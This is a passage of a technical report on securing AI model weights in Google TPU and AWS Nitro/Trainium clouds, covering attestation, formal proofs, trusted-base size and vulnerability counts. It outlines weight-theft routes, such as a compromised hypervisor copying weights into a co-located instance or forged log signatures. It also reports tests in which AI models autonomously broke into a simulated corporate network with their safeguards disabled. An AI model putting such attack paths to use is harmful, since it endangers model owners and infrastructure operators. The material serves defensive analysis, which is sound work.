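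None of the findings describes a way to copy weights, but some of the consultants' other observations are more relevant to that risk. Together, the three main server programs could contact more than 370 other services, and the consultants had time for only a light check of each. The lists that limit these connections are meant to prevent accidents, and a malicious program could ignore them.

The consultants concluded that user data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to allow it. In their example, Borg Prime would issue a fraudulent token to a modified front-end server, which would send copies of the data elsewhere. They thought that any company that builds the inference hardware unavoidably has this power, because it could design the chip with a hidden way to send data out. They considered the system strong against a single malicious employee, who would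 need to get past separate procedures for Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs.

This conclusion is reasonable for the design, but it is weaker evidence of how the system runs, because the consultants relied on Google's own tools and explanations for some checks. For example, they watched over a shared screen as Google staff crashed the programs to show that no memory dump appeared.

#### The ledger of binaries

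Google publishes the SHA-256 hash of each application binary in a ledger before the binary handles any requests. If Google deployed a special version to one group of servers, it would have to either publish that version's hash or break this rule.

Outsiders can read the ledger, but Anderson and colleagues found that, at launch, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check that the servers ran what it listed. The instructions for auditors didn't explain how to tell a genuine signing key from a malicious one. Some settings that affect security might have been missing from the log. The checking tool repeated whatever text someone gave it, so an attacker could make it display a false success message. Google says it has since fixed the tool.

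The log's signatures use the elliptic curve P-256, which Garrett suspects is weaker than people thought. If he is right, an attacker might be able to forge an endorsement of a malicious binary without Google's key.

As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it included only binaries from the ledger. That would make a change to the binaries much harder to hide. The experts would still depend on Titan and Borg Prime to produce accurate evidence.

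### What carries over from user data to weights

Several of Private AI Compute's protections would also help protect weights. An employee who can't open a command line on a TPU server can't easily copy its memory, and a server with altered software shouldn't receive the credentials it needs to join the service. Encrypted connections and limits on outgoing data also make theft harder.

The service's other protections for user data don't protect the weights. The service discards each request when the user's session ends, but the weights stay in TPU memory as long as the model is running. It also hides users' network addresses by sending traffic through relays that Cloudflare and Fastly run, so an attacker who breaks into one server can't easily find a chosen person's data. A weight thief doesn't need to find a particular server, because every server that runs the whole model has the same weights,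 though for very large models one server might hold only part of them. Google's brief also doesn't explain how the weights reach the TPUs or which service holds the key to them.

The power that NCC Group described is no threat to Gemini's weights, because Google owns them. Google's main concerns in protecting them are intruders and dishonest employees, which the design addresses directly. For an outside company that rents TPUs, confidential computing is supposed to remove Google from the trusted base. Private AI Compute doesn't do that, and Google hasn't offered its hardened platform in a form that customers can attest themselves.

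### One owner for every layer

A TPU server is in some ways easier to secure than an ordinary GPU server because Google signs most of its firmware. A thief has fewer signing keys to steal, and the owner of the weights has fewer companies to judge.

Google also controls its own boot firmware, so it can apply fixes without waiting for a server maker. Many operators had to wait for theirs to fix EntrySign. Google can use Titan to reject vulnerable versions of the firmware across its data centres. Titan's signature check on the firmware also gives some protection if a CPU's own check on microcode fails, as AMD's did. Google knows exactly what each server should contain, so it can more easily notice an unusual one.

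However, a mistake in a shared part could affect every server that uses it. Google requires several people to approve the most sensitive steps, which can stop one dishonest employee. Because they all work for Google, this would be little help against a decision by management or a government order. No separate company could refuse a suspicious firmware update for a TPU in Google's cloud, whereas a cloud company could in principle refuse one for an Nvidia GPU.

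The 8tx would add one party besides Google, because AMD makes the CPU and signs its attestation reports. Google couldn't easily fake the CPU's part of the evidence, but AMD can't vouch for the TPU's firmware, so the owner of the weights would still have to trust Google for the chip that holds them. Apple's service on Google Cloud goes further by using another company's GPUs and, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe, a host stack that outsiders can inspect. Google hasn't announced an equivalent for TPU customers.

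A customer can also separate the vendor from the operator by running TPUs outside Google's data centres. Vahdat says that Google has begun letting customers put TPUs in their own data centres, and TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to do so with the 8tx. Such a customer controls the building, the network and possibly the host software, while Google still supplies the chip and libtpu. Whether the customer also controls start-up checks depends on who receives Titan's reports there, and Google's published account of Titan covers only its own data centres.

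## AWS's Nitro System and its Trainium and Inferentia chips

Like Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out accelerators of its own design, Trainium and Inferentia, in servers that it also designs and runs. Amazon originally made Inferentia for serving models and Trainium for training them, but Trainium now serves models too. AWS uses the latest version, Trainium3, to run models for customers through its Bedrock service, and connects up to 144 of the chips in one system.

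To run their own software, customers rent a virtual machine, which AWS calls an instance, from its EC2 service. In a white paper, AWS (2024) describes the Nitro System as the platform under every EC2 instance launched since the beginning of 2018.

### What Nitro takes off the main CPU

On a conventional cloud server, an operating system on the main CPU handles networking, storage and remote administration for all the virtual machines. AWS removed that operating system, along with the administrator login that exposes customers' memory, and divided its work among the parts that AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes:

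| Component | Job | What a compromise could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Cards | Networking, storage and the encryption of both | Keys for disks and network traffic, and any weights that only those keys protect |
| Nitro Controller (the main Nitro Card) | Starts and manages the server | Probably everything, because it supplies the hypervisor and checks the firmware |
| Nitro Security Chip | Guards the firmware on the main board | Firmware, and through it the virtual machines |
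| Nitro Hypervisor | Divides the CPU and memory, assigns devices | The virtual machines' memory, except on the newest servers |

The Nitro Cards connect to the main board over PCIe but have their own processors and firmware. The encryption keys for a customer's disks exist in readable form only in the cards' own memory. If AWS's disk encryption is the only protection on a weights file, a card decrypts the file before the virtual machine receives it. The card handles only ciphertext if the owner also encrypts the file and decrypts it inside the virtual machine.

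A server starts in this order:

1. The Controller's boot ROM checks the Controller's own firmware. A security chip releases the keys for the next stage only if nothing has changed. Otherwise, the server goes out of service.
2. The Controller checks the BIOS, the management controller's firmware and the other firmware, while the Security Chip holds the main CPUs in reset.
3. The Security Chip releases the CPUs.
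4. The Controller gives the CPUs the hypervisor on a read-only drive.

AWS has used formal methods to check the boot ROM, which it can't change after manufacture. It has also proved that the code that reads commands from the network has no memory-safety errors, whatever the input.

The Security Chip is most useful on bare-metal servers, where the tenant controls the main CPUs and there is no hypervisor. It stops those CPUs from rewriting the firmware, so a tenant shouldn't be able to leave altered firmware for the next tenant, as Eclypsium did on IBM's cloud. It can also block the internal link between the main CPU and the management controller.

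#### A hypervisor without a login

The Nitro Hypervisor has no shell, networking software, general-purpose file system or device drivers. AWS staff manage it through a fixed set of authenticated and logged commands. AWS says none of these commands can read a customer's data.

The Nitro hypervisor never starts a connection itself. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, EC2 would treat any attempt to do so as a sign of a flaw or a break-in and raise an alarm. This makes it harder to steal a large model through the hypervisor, but probably not impossible. An attacker who took over the hypervisor and also rented an instance on the same server could copy the weights into that instance's memory and send them out from there.

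AWS can replace the hypervisor with a new signed version while instances keep running. It can therefore fix a flaw without waiting for customers to restart or for a server maker to release an update. The same mechanism lets AWS change the most privileged code on the main CPU while a customer's model is in memory.

### How an instance gets its accelerator

When a customer starts an instance with accelerators, the Controller instructs the hypervisor to create the virtual machine. The hypervisor reserves memory and CPU cores for it and assigns the accelerators by passthrough. AWS's *Confidential computing* says these connections use SR-IOV.

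As in other passthrough arrangements, the driver runs in the virtual machine, and the host has no equivalent of Nvidia's vGPU manager. The hypervisor still recovers from hardware errors and has to limit which memory the accelerator can reach. In its account of the hypervisor, AWS doesn't explain how it clears an accelerator's memory between customers, so the owner of the weights has to trust that it does.

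#### The Neuron software

Inside the virtual machine, the customer runs Neuron, AWS's software for both families of chip.

| Layer | Where it runs | Can outsiders read the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions for PyTorch and vLLM | Serving program | Yes |
| Compiler | Usually before the model is in service | No |
| Runtime library | Serving program | No |
| Kernel driver | Virtual machine's kernel | Yes |
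| Firmware | Trainium or Inferentia chip | No |

The compiler turns the model into programs for the chip. The runtime library loads those programs and the weights, and calls the kernel driver, which allocates the chip's memory and starts the DMA transfers. AWS distributes the driver as source code, which each machine compiles for its own kernel, but ships the runtime as a binary.

AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* describes the open code as covering "some of its components". It lists the PyTorch extension and the vLLM integration but not the runtime, compiler or firmware. The list also omits the kernel driver, so it isn't a complete guide to the open code.

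A model owner can therefore read the code above and below the runtime, but the runtime itself is a closed library. The weights pass through it, much as they pass through CUDA on an Nvidia GPU and libtpu on a TPU. Outsiders know even less about the firmware, and there seems to be no published study of Trainium like Gu and colleagues' study of the H100.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Hypervisor is small for a hypervisor, but it still manages scheduling, resource allocation and AWS's own features. Until recently, all of that code had enough privilege to read customers' memory. In December 2025, AWS announced a separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that runs beneath the hypervisor and only isolates virtual machines from each other.

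According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine controls the stage-two translation tables, which map each virtual machine's memory to the server's physical memory. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it can no longer access them directly. It has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting. If this works as AWS intends, a flaw in the rest of the hypervisor could stop a service but couldn't reveal its weights, so that code would no longer have to be trusted to keep them secret.

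The Nitro Isolation Engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, AWS's Arm CPU, where it is always on. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but the proofs concern the engine, not the whole hypervisor.

#### What AWS proved

The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, which leaves out features that are hard to reason about. They then described its behaviour in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The models and proofs totalled about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by mid-2026.

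In the first of two methods, the engineers wrote a contract for each hypercall, of the kind Nvidia uses in SPARK, and proved that the code always finishes and meets it. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives a simple example. If a virtual CPU makes a hypercall to turn on a virtual CPU that is already on, the engine must return a particular error code and leave everything else unchanged. The proofs also rule out buffer overflows and other memory errors.

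A contract for each call doesn't show that a series of correct calls keeps a secret. For that, the engineers proved a property called noninterference. Write s ~ t if an observer can't tell two states of the server apart. The property is roughly:

if s ~ t, and the same operation turns s into s′ and t into t′, then s′ ~ t′

Suppose two servers differ only in that a customer's virtual machine holds the weights of model A on one and model B on the other. The servers initially look the same to an observer outside that virtual machine. If no operation can make them look different, the observer can never learn which weights are there or any part of them. The proof allows some exceptions for information that a virtual machine is permitted to reveal.

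The engineers separately proved integrity by showing that operations on one virtual machine don't change another's private state. Amazon Science also says that the engine always clears a virtual machine's memory before reusing that memory, which would remove weights left in main memory but not those in the accelerator's memory.

#### What the proofs leave out

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proofs, say that these cover the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some handling of memory faults. They planned to add the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller later.

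PCI is the biggest gap in the existing proofs for anyone serving a large model, because accelerators are PCI devices and read main memory by DMA. A mistake in the code that assigns them might let an accelerator reach another customer's memory, and the proofs wouldn't necessarily rule that out.

Saidi notes that the proofs also assume the Rust compiler translates the code correctly and the hardware behaves as expected. EntrySign, the flaw in AMD's CPUs, shows how hardware can fail even if the software above it is correct. Proofs of noninterference also usually don't cover timing, so they don't rule out an attacker learning something from how long an operation takes.

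The proofs also do not cover the software that handles the weights most directly. The accelerator's firmware, the Neuron driver and runtime, the guest operating system and the serving program are outside the engine. An intruder in the serving program could read the weights even if the engine worked exactly as proved.

The engine may not yet run on any server with accelerators. The first instances to use it, M9g and M9gd, are general-purpose machines without accelerators, and the announcements don't name any Trainium, Inferentia or GPU instance that has it. An owner could still serve a small model on the CPU of an M9g or M9gd instance.

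### Attestation of an EC2 instance

The Isolation Engine protects a virtual machine from outside but doesn't establish what is running inside it. AWS (2025) introduced EC2 instance attestation for this purpose in September 2025, including for instances with AI chips and GPUs. It relies on NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that the Nitro System provides to each instance. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS engineer Alex Graf explained how it works. For model weights, the process is:

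1. The owner builds a special machine image, called an attestable AMI, and records its expected hash.
2. When the instance starts, its firmware hashes one file that contains the kernel, the start-up program and the kernel's settings. It records the result in a NitroTPM register called PCR 4.
3. The settings include a hash of the main file system, so the value in PCR 4 depends on everything in the image.
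4. NitroTPM produces a document with the measurements. AWS signs it with a key that only Nitro systems can use.
5. The serving program sends the document to AWS's Key Management Service, which unlocks the key to the weights only if PCR 4 has the expected value.

The image shouldn't contain the weights, because Graf's method assumes that other people may see it. The owner stores the weights in a separate encrypted file, and the instance decrypts them after it starts.

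The measurements can cover the Neuron driver and runtime if the owner includes them in the image. The owner can't read the runtime's source code but would notice if someone replaced it. The hypervisor isn't part of the image, so the owner relies on AWS's signature for that layer.

Attestation can also keep out the owner's administrators. AWS's sample images contain no way to log in, and adding one would change the image's hash. A model developer can therefore let customers run a model in their own AWS accounts without letting them copy the weights. Whoever controls the key policy can still remove the attestation condition, as in the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, so the developer should control the key in this arrangement.

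AWS's older Nitro Enclaves feature splits off a small isolated virtual machine from an instance. Enclaves also support attestation, but Graf confirmed that they can't use GPUs, so they aren't suitable for serving large models.

#### No report from the chip

NitroTPM measures the virtual machine but not the accelerator. AWS (2024) announced plans to extend its encrypted handling of sensitive data to Trainium2 and to instances with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Customers could decrypt weights and load them into an accelerator only after their software had passed its checks. The plan also included encrypting all externally accessible links between devices.

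Instance attestation seems to let a model's owner check the software on an instance. But as of late 2026, AWS doesn't appear to have announced any way for a Trainium or Inferentia chip to sign a report about its own firmware, as an H100 does, so the owner has to trust AWS about which firmware a Trainium chip is running.

### Mantle and the weights inside Bedrock

Many companies use models through Bedrock, where AWS runs the servers, instead of renting instances. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) describes Mantle, a new inference engine for Bedrock. AWS says that no operator can log in to Mantle's servers, which have no remote command line or serial console, and that every software update needs a valid signature.

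Mantle uses EC2 instance attestation internally. According to AWS, signed NitroTPM measurements back the services that handle model weights and process customers' prompts.

Mantle serves some models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, both listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). According to LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, it also serves Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights are secret.

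AWS explicitly promises that operators have no access to customers' prompts and answers. For weights, it mentions the measurements but doesn't say who checks them or who controls the key. Model developers such as Anthropic can't enter the Bedrock-owned account where inference runs. If only AWS checks the measurements, they help protect the weights against an intruder or a dishonest employee who changes the software, but not against a decision by AWS itself.

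### Protection from AWS itself

AWS designs the hardware, runs the servers and signs the evidence about them. With Nvidia's confidential mode on another company's cloud, different companies do these jobs:

| | Nvidia GPU in confidential mode | Trainium on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the accelerator | Nvidia | AWS |
| Who runs the server | Cloud company | AWS |
| What keeps the operator out of the virtual machine's memory | CPU encryption, with keys the hypervisor doesn't have | A hypervisor with no command for reading it |
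| Who signs the report on the virtual machine | AMD or Intel | AWS |
| Who signs the report on the accelerator | Nvidia | No such report announced |

AWS's newer servers encrypt all main memory, which helps against someone who tampers with the memory modules. On most instances, this encryption doesn't stop the hypervisor from reading that memory. Some instances offer AMD's SEV-SNP, which gives each instance its own encryption key, but SEV-SNP alone doesn't protect weights on an accelerator.

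If AWS decided to read a customer's weights, or a government ordered it to, AWS could in principle sign both a hypervisor that copied them and a report that looked normal. Its assurances against this consist mostly of descriptions of the design, an outside review and a contract.

#### The NCC Group review

AWS hired NCC Group to examine the Nitro System in late 2022 and early 2023. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the report, evaluates seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can access customer content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan concluded that the design supported all seven.

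They also described safeguards that AWS hadn't included in the seven claims. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the security controls. Quotas limit how many systems an authorised employee can affect, so the damage from abuse should resemble a small hardware failure.

Redford and Kuan reviewed the design by interviewing AWS engineers and reading AWS's documents. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine the code in detail. The hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, and the physical security of the buildings were outside the scope. They wrote that they couldn't confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. They also offered no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was forced to.

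The review therefore supports the claim that Nitro has no built-in way for an employee to read weights. It provides little evidence about bugs and even less about what AWS could do under government pressure. It also predates instance attestation, Mantle and the Isolation Engine.

In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori presented NCC Group's findings as confirmation of AWS's claims. That is accurate if the claims are about the design, but customers might reasonably have assumed that NCC Group had tested a server.

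#### AWS's reply

AWS defines confidential computing as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access. By that definition, every Nitro instance provides it by default, and customers don't have to change their software. AWS rejects the idea that a cloud provider needs another company's encryption technology to offer confidential computing.

At a conference in June 2026, AWS engineer Matt Wilson argued that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", so the engineer's job is to give people good reasons for it (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). He pointed to the separate Nitro Cards, the lack of any login, the logs of administrative commands and AWS's Service Terms, which include the restrictions on operators' access.

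Nobody can avoid trusting a vendor. A customer who uses Nvidia's confidential mode trusts Nvidia and a CPU maker, whose firmware is also mostly closed. The cloud company also has physical access to the server, which an attack like TEE.fail requires.

AWS could read a customer's weights on its own chips without any other company's help, whereas on an Nvidia system a cloud company would normally have to break another company's protections or get that company's cooperation. The Service Terms give AWS a legal reason not to read the weights, but a contract can only help a customer after a theft, and compensation can't make copied weights secret again. The terms are probably more useful to a customer worried about AWS's commercial behaviour than to one worried about a secret government order.

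AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. This would go further than the 2023 review, because outsiders could check the code itself. Customers would still need evidence, preferably from someone other than AWS, that the server holding their weights is running that code.

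## Estimating the size of the trusted base from code and vulnerability records

AWS's engineers could prove properties of the Nitro Isolation Engine because they wrote it to do one job. Nobody has comparable proofs for a whole GPU driver or for Linux, so an owner of model weights has to estimate how risky those layers are. People usually look at the amount of code, since more code usually contains more mistakes, and at the number of flaws already found in it. An estimate based on either figure can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

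### How much code there is

LinuxBot's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* cites a count by the news site Phoronix of 39.2 million lines in an early test release of Linux 7.0. By July 2026, the total had passed 43 million, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), and AMD's GPU driver was the largest single part.

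Any one server runs far less code than that. Linux supports many families of processor and thousands of devices, and the compiler skips code that a machine doesn't need. The source specific to x86, the processor type in most servers, is under half a million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines*. Much of AMD's driver consists of automatically generated header files, which list the registers of every GPU it supports and contain almost no logic that could have bugs.

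Counting only the relevant code gives much smaller numbers. *Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis et al., 2024) counts about two million lines compiled into Ubuntu's version of the Linux 5.19 kernel. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao et al., 2023) counts 607,689 lines in the parts of AMD's Linux 5.17 driver that one GPU needs. Wu (2023) gives 1.79 million lines for the AMD driver in the older Linux 5.9. That count is larger because *Honeycomb* leaves out the code for other GPUs.

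Firmware is harder to measure because vendors publish only binaries. The GSP firmware that threedots.ovh examined was 39 megabytes, but its main block of executable code was only about 9.7 megabytes, and most of the rest was data. In the kernels that Kuvaiskii and colleagues measured, each line of source produced roughly 8 to 12 bytes of machine code. At that rate, the GSP's code would come from about 0.8 to 1.2 million lines. The GSP has a different type of processor, so this conversion is crude, but it suggests that the closed firmware is about as large as Nvidia's open kernel modules.

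| Component | Size | Date or version | Counting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, all source | 39.2 million lines | 7.0 test release, 2026 | Phoronix's count of code and headers |
| Linux, all source | Over 43 million lines | 7.2, July 2026 | The line-counting tool cloc |
| Linux as Ubuntu compiles it | 2.05 million lines | 5.19 | Only lines that go into the kernel |
| AMD kernel driver, all source | Nearly 6.4 million lines | 7.2, July 2026 | Includes generated headers |
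| AMD kernel driver for one GPU | 607,689 lines | 5.17 | Only the parts an RX 6900 XT needs |
| ROCm's HIP library and runtimes | 397,151 lines | 5.4.0 | Leaves out compilers and maths libraries |
| Nvidia's open kernel modules | About 1 million lines | First release, 2022 | Rough total, with no well-documented newer count |
| Nvidia GSP firmware | 39 megabytes, of which 9.7 are main code | Driver 515.43.04, 2022 | File size |
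| Nitro Isolation Engine | 330,000 lines of models and proofs | Mid-2026 | AWS's figure, which doesn't give the size of the engine itself |
| Caliptra | 1.64 million logic gates | 2025 | Hardware only, though anyone can count the open firmware |
| CUDA, Google's libtpu, AWS's Neuron runtime | No public figure | | |
| TPU, Trainium and most other accelerator firmware | No public line count | | |

Moving code from one row to another can make a component smaller without shrinking the trusted base. In 2022 the main object file of Nvidia's older, closed kernel module was 44 megabytes. The open replacement's was 6.3 megabytes, but it also needs 39 megabytes of GSP firmware. The comparison isn't exact, because the closed module also supported older GPUs and contained some firmware of its own.

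AMD's firmware is smaller relative to the number of GPU generations it covers. Nvidia's GSP firmware for three GPU generations took up 62 megabytes when the company added it to Linux's shared firmware collection, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. AMD's folder was 80 megabytes and covered all its GPUs from the previous decade and more.

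### From lines to reachable flaws

A simple formula connects code size to risk:

N = L × d × r

N is the expected number of undiscovered flaws that a particular attacker can reach. L is the number of lines in the trusted base, d is the number of flaws per line, and r is the share of those flaws that the attacker can reach.

Suppose the attacker is another customer on the server that holds the weights. The customer has a container in the shared-host case and a virtual machine with its own GPU in the passthrough case.

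The low value for the shared host is 1.5 million lines of code, the total that Mai and colleagues found for the Linux kernel with AMD's driver, excluding firmware. The high value is about 4.2 million, the sum of Ubuntu's compiled kernel, Nvidia's modules and the largest estimate for the GSP. With passthrough, the GPU driver is no longer on the host. The low value is then 1.1 million, for a trimmed kernel like the one Kuvaiskii and colleagues measured for AWS's lightweight Firecracker virtual machines. The high value is 3.2 million, for Ubuntu's kernel and the GSP.

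Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, counted 9,746 valid CVEs for kernel bugs that developers fixed between 2019 and 2025. That is about 0.24 per thousand lines in a kernel of 40 million lines. The density of serious flaws could be lower, since many of those CVEs are minor, or higher, since the count omits undiscovered flaws and generated headers inflate the number of lines. A range of 0.05 to 1 per thousand lines allows for both possibilities.

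The reachable share is the least certain value, because nobody seems to have measured it for a GPU server. A container can send the host's kernel a wide range of requests, so 5 to 50 percent is plausible. A virtual machine interacts mainly with the hypervisor's code and the GPU's firmware, which suggests 0.5 to 10 percent.

| | Shared host, low | Shared host, high | Passthrough, low | Passthrough, high |
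|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines (L) | 1.5 million | 4.2 million | 1.1 million | 3.2 million |
| Flaws per thousand lines (d) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Reachable share (r) | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Reachable flaws (N) | About 4 | 2,100 | About 0.3 | 320 |

The high estimate is about 560 times the low one for the shared host and more than 1,000 times for passthrough. Code size, the only term anyone can count, contributes a factor of less than three. Flaw density contributes a factor of 20, and the reachable share contributes a factor of 10 or 20.

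Most of the difference between the two arrangements comes from the reachable share. At the geometric midpoint of each range, the shared host has about ten times as many reachable flaws as the passthrough server. The reachable share accounts for a factor of about seven and the number of lines for only 1.3. Kuvaiskii and colleagues found a similar effect in confidential virtual machines, where the attacker is the host. Intel's hardened version of the Ubuntu kernel had almost as many lines as the original, but it read untrusted input from the host in 1,098 places instead of 15,628.

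An attacker needs only one usable flaw. If flaws occur independently and N are expected within reach, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N). With the low values, this is about 98 percent for the shared host and 24 percent for passthrough. With the high values, passthrough also reaches practically 100 percent. The estimate is too rough to rank two cloud companies, but it supports the view that a container on a shared host is a poor place for valuable weights.

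However, many flaws only crash the machine, and a flaw in the firmware of one tenant's passthrough GPU doesn't by itself expose another tenant's weights. The formula also treats all lines of code alike, although GPU drivers seem to have more than their share of serious flaws. Google recorded nine privilege-escalation flaws in Android in 2023 that attackers exploited before a fix existed. Four were in GPU drivers, according to Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*.

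### Reading the vulnerability records

The number of CVEs in Nvidia's GPU software bulletins has grown quickly. Nvidia listed six in October 2025, and TechRadar counted 14 in May 2026. The September 2026 bulletin that included CVE-2026-47574 had 114, of which 98 were in the display driver. HardverFokusz.hu reports that one was rated critical, 76 high and 37 medium. The driver flaws included memory errors, faulty access checks and integer overflows, and Security NEXT reports that some were in firmware.

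Nvidia fixed about eight times as many driver flaws in September as in May. Someone probably searched the code much harder, or Nvidia may have saved up fixes for one release, since the driver can't have become eight times worse in four months. The September total also gives a rough check on the formula. Nvidia's open modules and the GSP firmware together have around two million lines, so 98 flaws are about 0.05 per thousand lines. That one day's fixes already match the low value for flaw density, and Nvidia has since fixed at least one more serious driver flaw. The comparison is loose because some of the 98 flaws were in Windows code, but the low value is probably too optimistic for this driver.

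#### What the Linux numbers count

The Linux record shows how much a count depends on policy:

| Year of the fix | Valid CVEs from the kernel's own team |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 17 |
| 2021 | 732 |
| 2022 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 3,069 |
| 2025 | 2,421 |

Linux had more flaws in 2019 than the two recorded for that year. The kernel's developers took over numbering their own CVEs in February 2024, then went back and numbered some earlier fixes. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying that Linux went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

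The team also accepts any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, so almost any kernel bug fix can get a CVE (SC Media, *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs*, 2026). In 2024 heise's *Linux* reported complaints, some from kernel developers, that many entries described no real vulnerability. By then the team had issued about 3,375 CVE numbers and withdrawn around a hundred.

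In the first half of 2026, Linux had 2,308 CVEs, Microsoft had 843 and Apple had 284, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, attributes Linux's lead to responsible reporting. He has an interest in saying so, but we can't conclude from these counts that Linux is nearly three times as unsafe as Microsoft's products, because the organisations use different rules for assigning CVEs.

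The same problem affects any comparison between AMD and Nvidia. AMD's driver is part of the Linux kernel, so the kernel team assigns CVE numbers to its flaws under the low threshold. Nvidia distributes its modules separately and assigns its own CVE numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23276* (2025) shows 326 Nvidia entries in one 180-day period, across all its products. AMD's own bulletins, such as the May 2026 bulletin listing 21 flaws, mostly cover firmware, hardware and software outside the kernel. Comparing those 21 with Nvidia's 114 would leave out many of the flaws in AMD's driver.

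Most entries in a long list of CVEs don't matter to a given server. In July 2026, a contributor to an Openwall mailing list used Anthropic's Claude models to sort 481 kernel CVEs (Openwall, 2026). The first stage set aside 214 as clearly not urgent from their metadata alone, leaving 267 for a closer reading of each fix.

### Why silence is weak evidence

TPUs and Trainium chips have hardly any public vulnerability records. As with GSP-RM, this is weak evidence that the code is sound, because outside researchers can usually only rent the chips. Google and AWS also patch their own servers, so customers often have nothing to install and the companies have less reason to publish the vulnerabilities they fix.

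An empty vulnerability record is weak evidence that a chip's firmware has few flaws. Suppose one chip's firmware has 50 flaws and another's has five. If researchers find 2 percent of the flaws and the vendor publishes half of what they find, the expected number of entries is 0.5 for the first chip and 0.05 for the second. By the same formula as before, the first chip would have no entries about 61 percent of the time and the second about 95 percent. An empty record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely for the safer chip.

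But if researchers searched thoroughly enough to find 40 percent of the flaws, the worse chip would have about ten entries on average, and an empty record would almost rule out the worse chip. An owner interpreting a clean record should therefore ask who has searched, with what access, and whether the vendor had agreed to publish the results.

### How AI changes the search

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Linux releases from 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 bugs with CVEs. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news item. Many of the fixed bugs are old. Some CVE entries for Intel's GPU driver credit AI-assisted analysis of the source code, and Intel's security staff confirmed the findings. Phoronix, quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs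 Per Release* (2026), describes most of the new entries as lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure drivers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how cheaply AI can carry out a whole attack. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

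| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures and adds that the fastest run cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also involved a company network rather than GPU firmware, so it doesn't show that a model could break into a GSP for $168.

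An earlier AISI test is more relevant to closed firmware because it involved reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its binary. Outsiders have to study GSP-RM and libtpu this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to solve a task that AISI thought would take a human expert around 12 hours, according to Digital Today. Vendors of closed firmware have benefited from the difficulty of reverse engineering. If it gets much easier, researchers and attackers will both find more vulnerabilities, and the short public record for accelerator firmware will probably grow even if the code gets no worse.

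In the formula, AI raises the chance that someone finds a flaw in existing code, not the number of flaws there. Defenders can use the same tools, but they also have to install the fixes. The kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days in July. Jan Schaumann of the network company Akamai, quoted in SC Media, thinks reviewing each one is becoming impractical and suggests weekly fleet-wide updates as one option. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle. An operator that updates its inference nodes once a quarter leaves attackers months to exploit flaws, and AI can help them do it.

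### Shrinking the base by design

Faster patching reduces the number of known flaws on a server. Engineers can also reduce L or r by changing the design.

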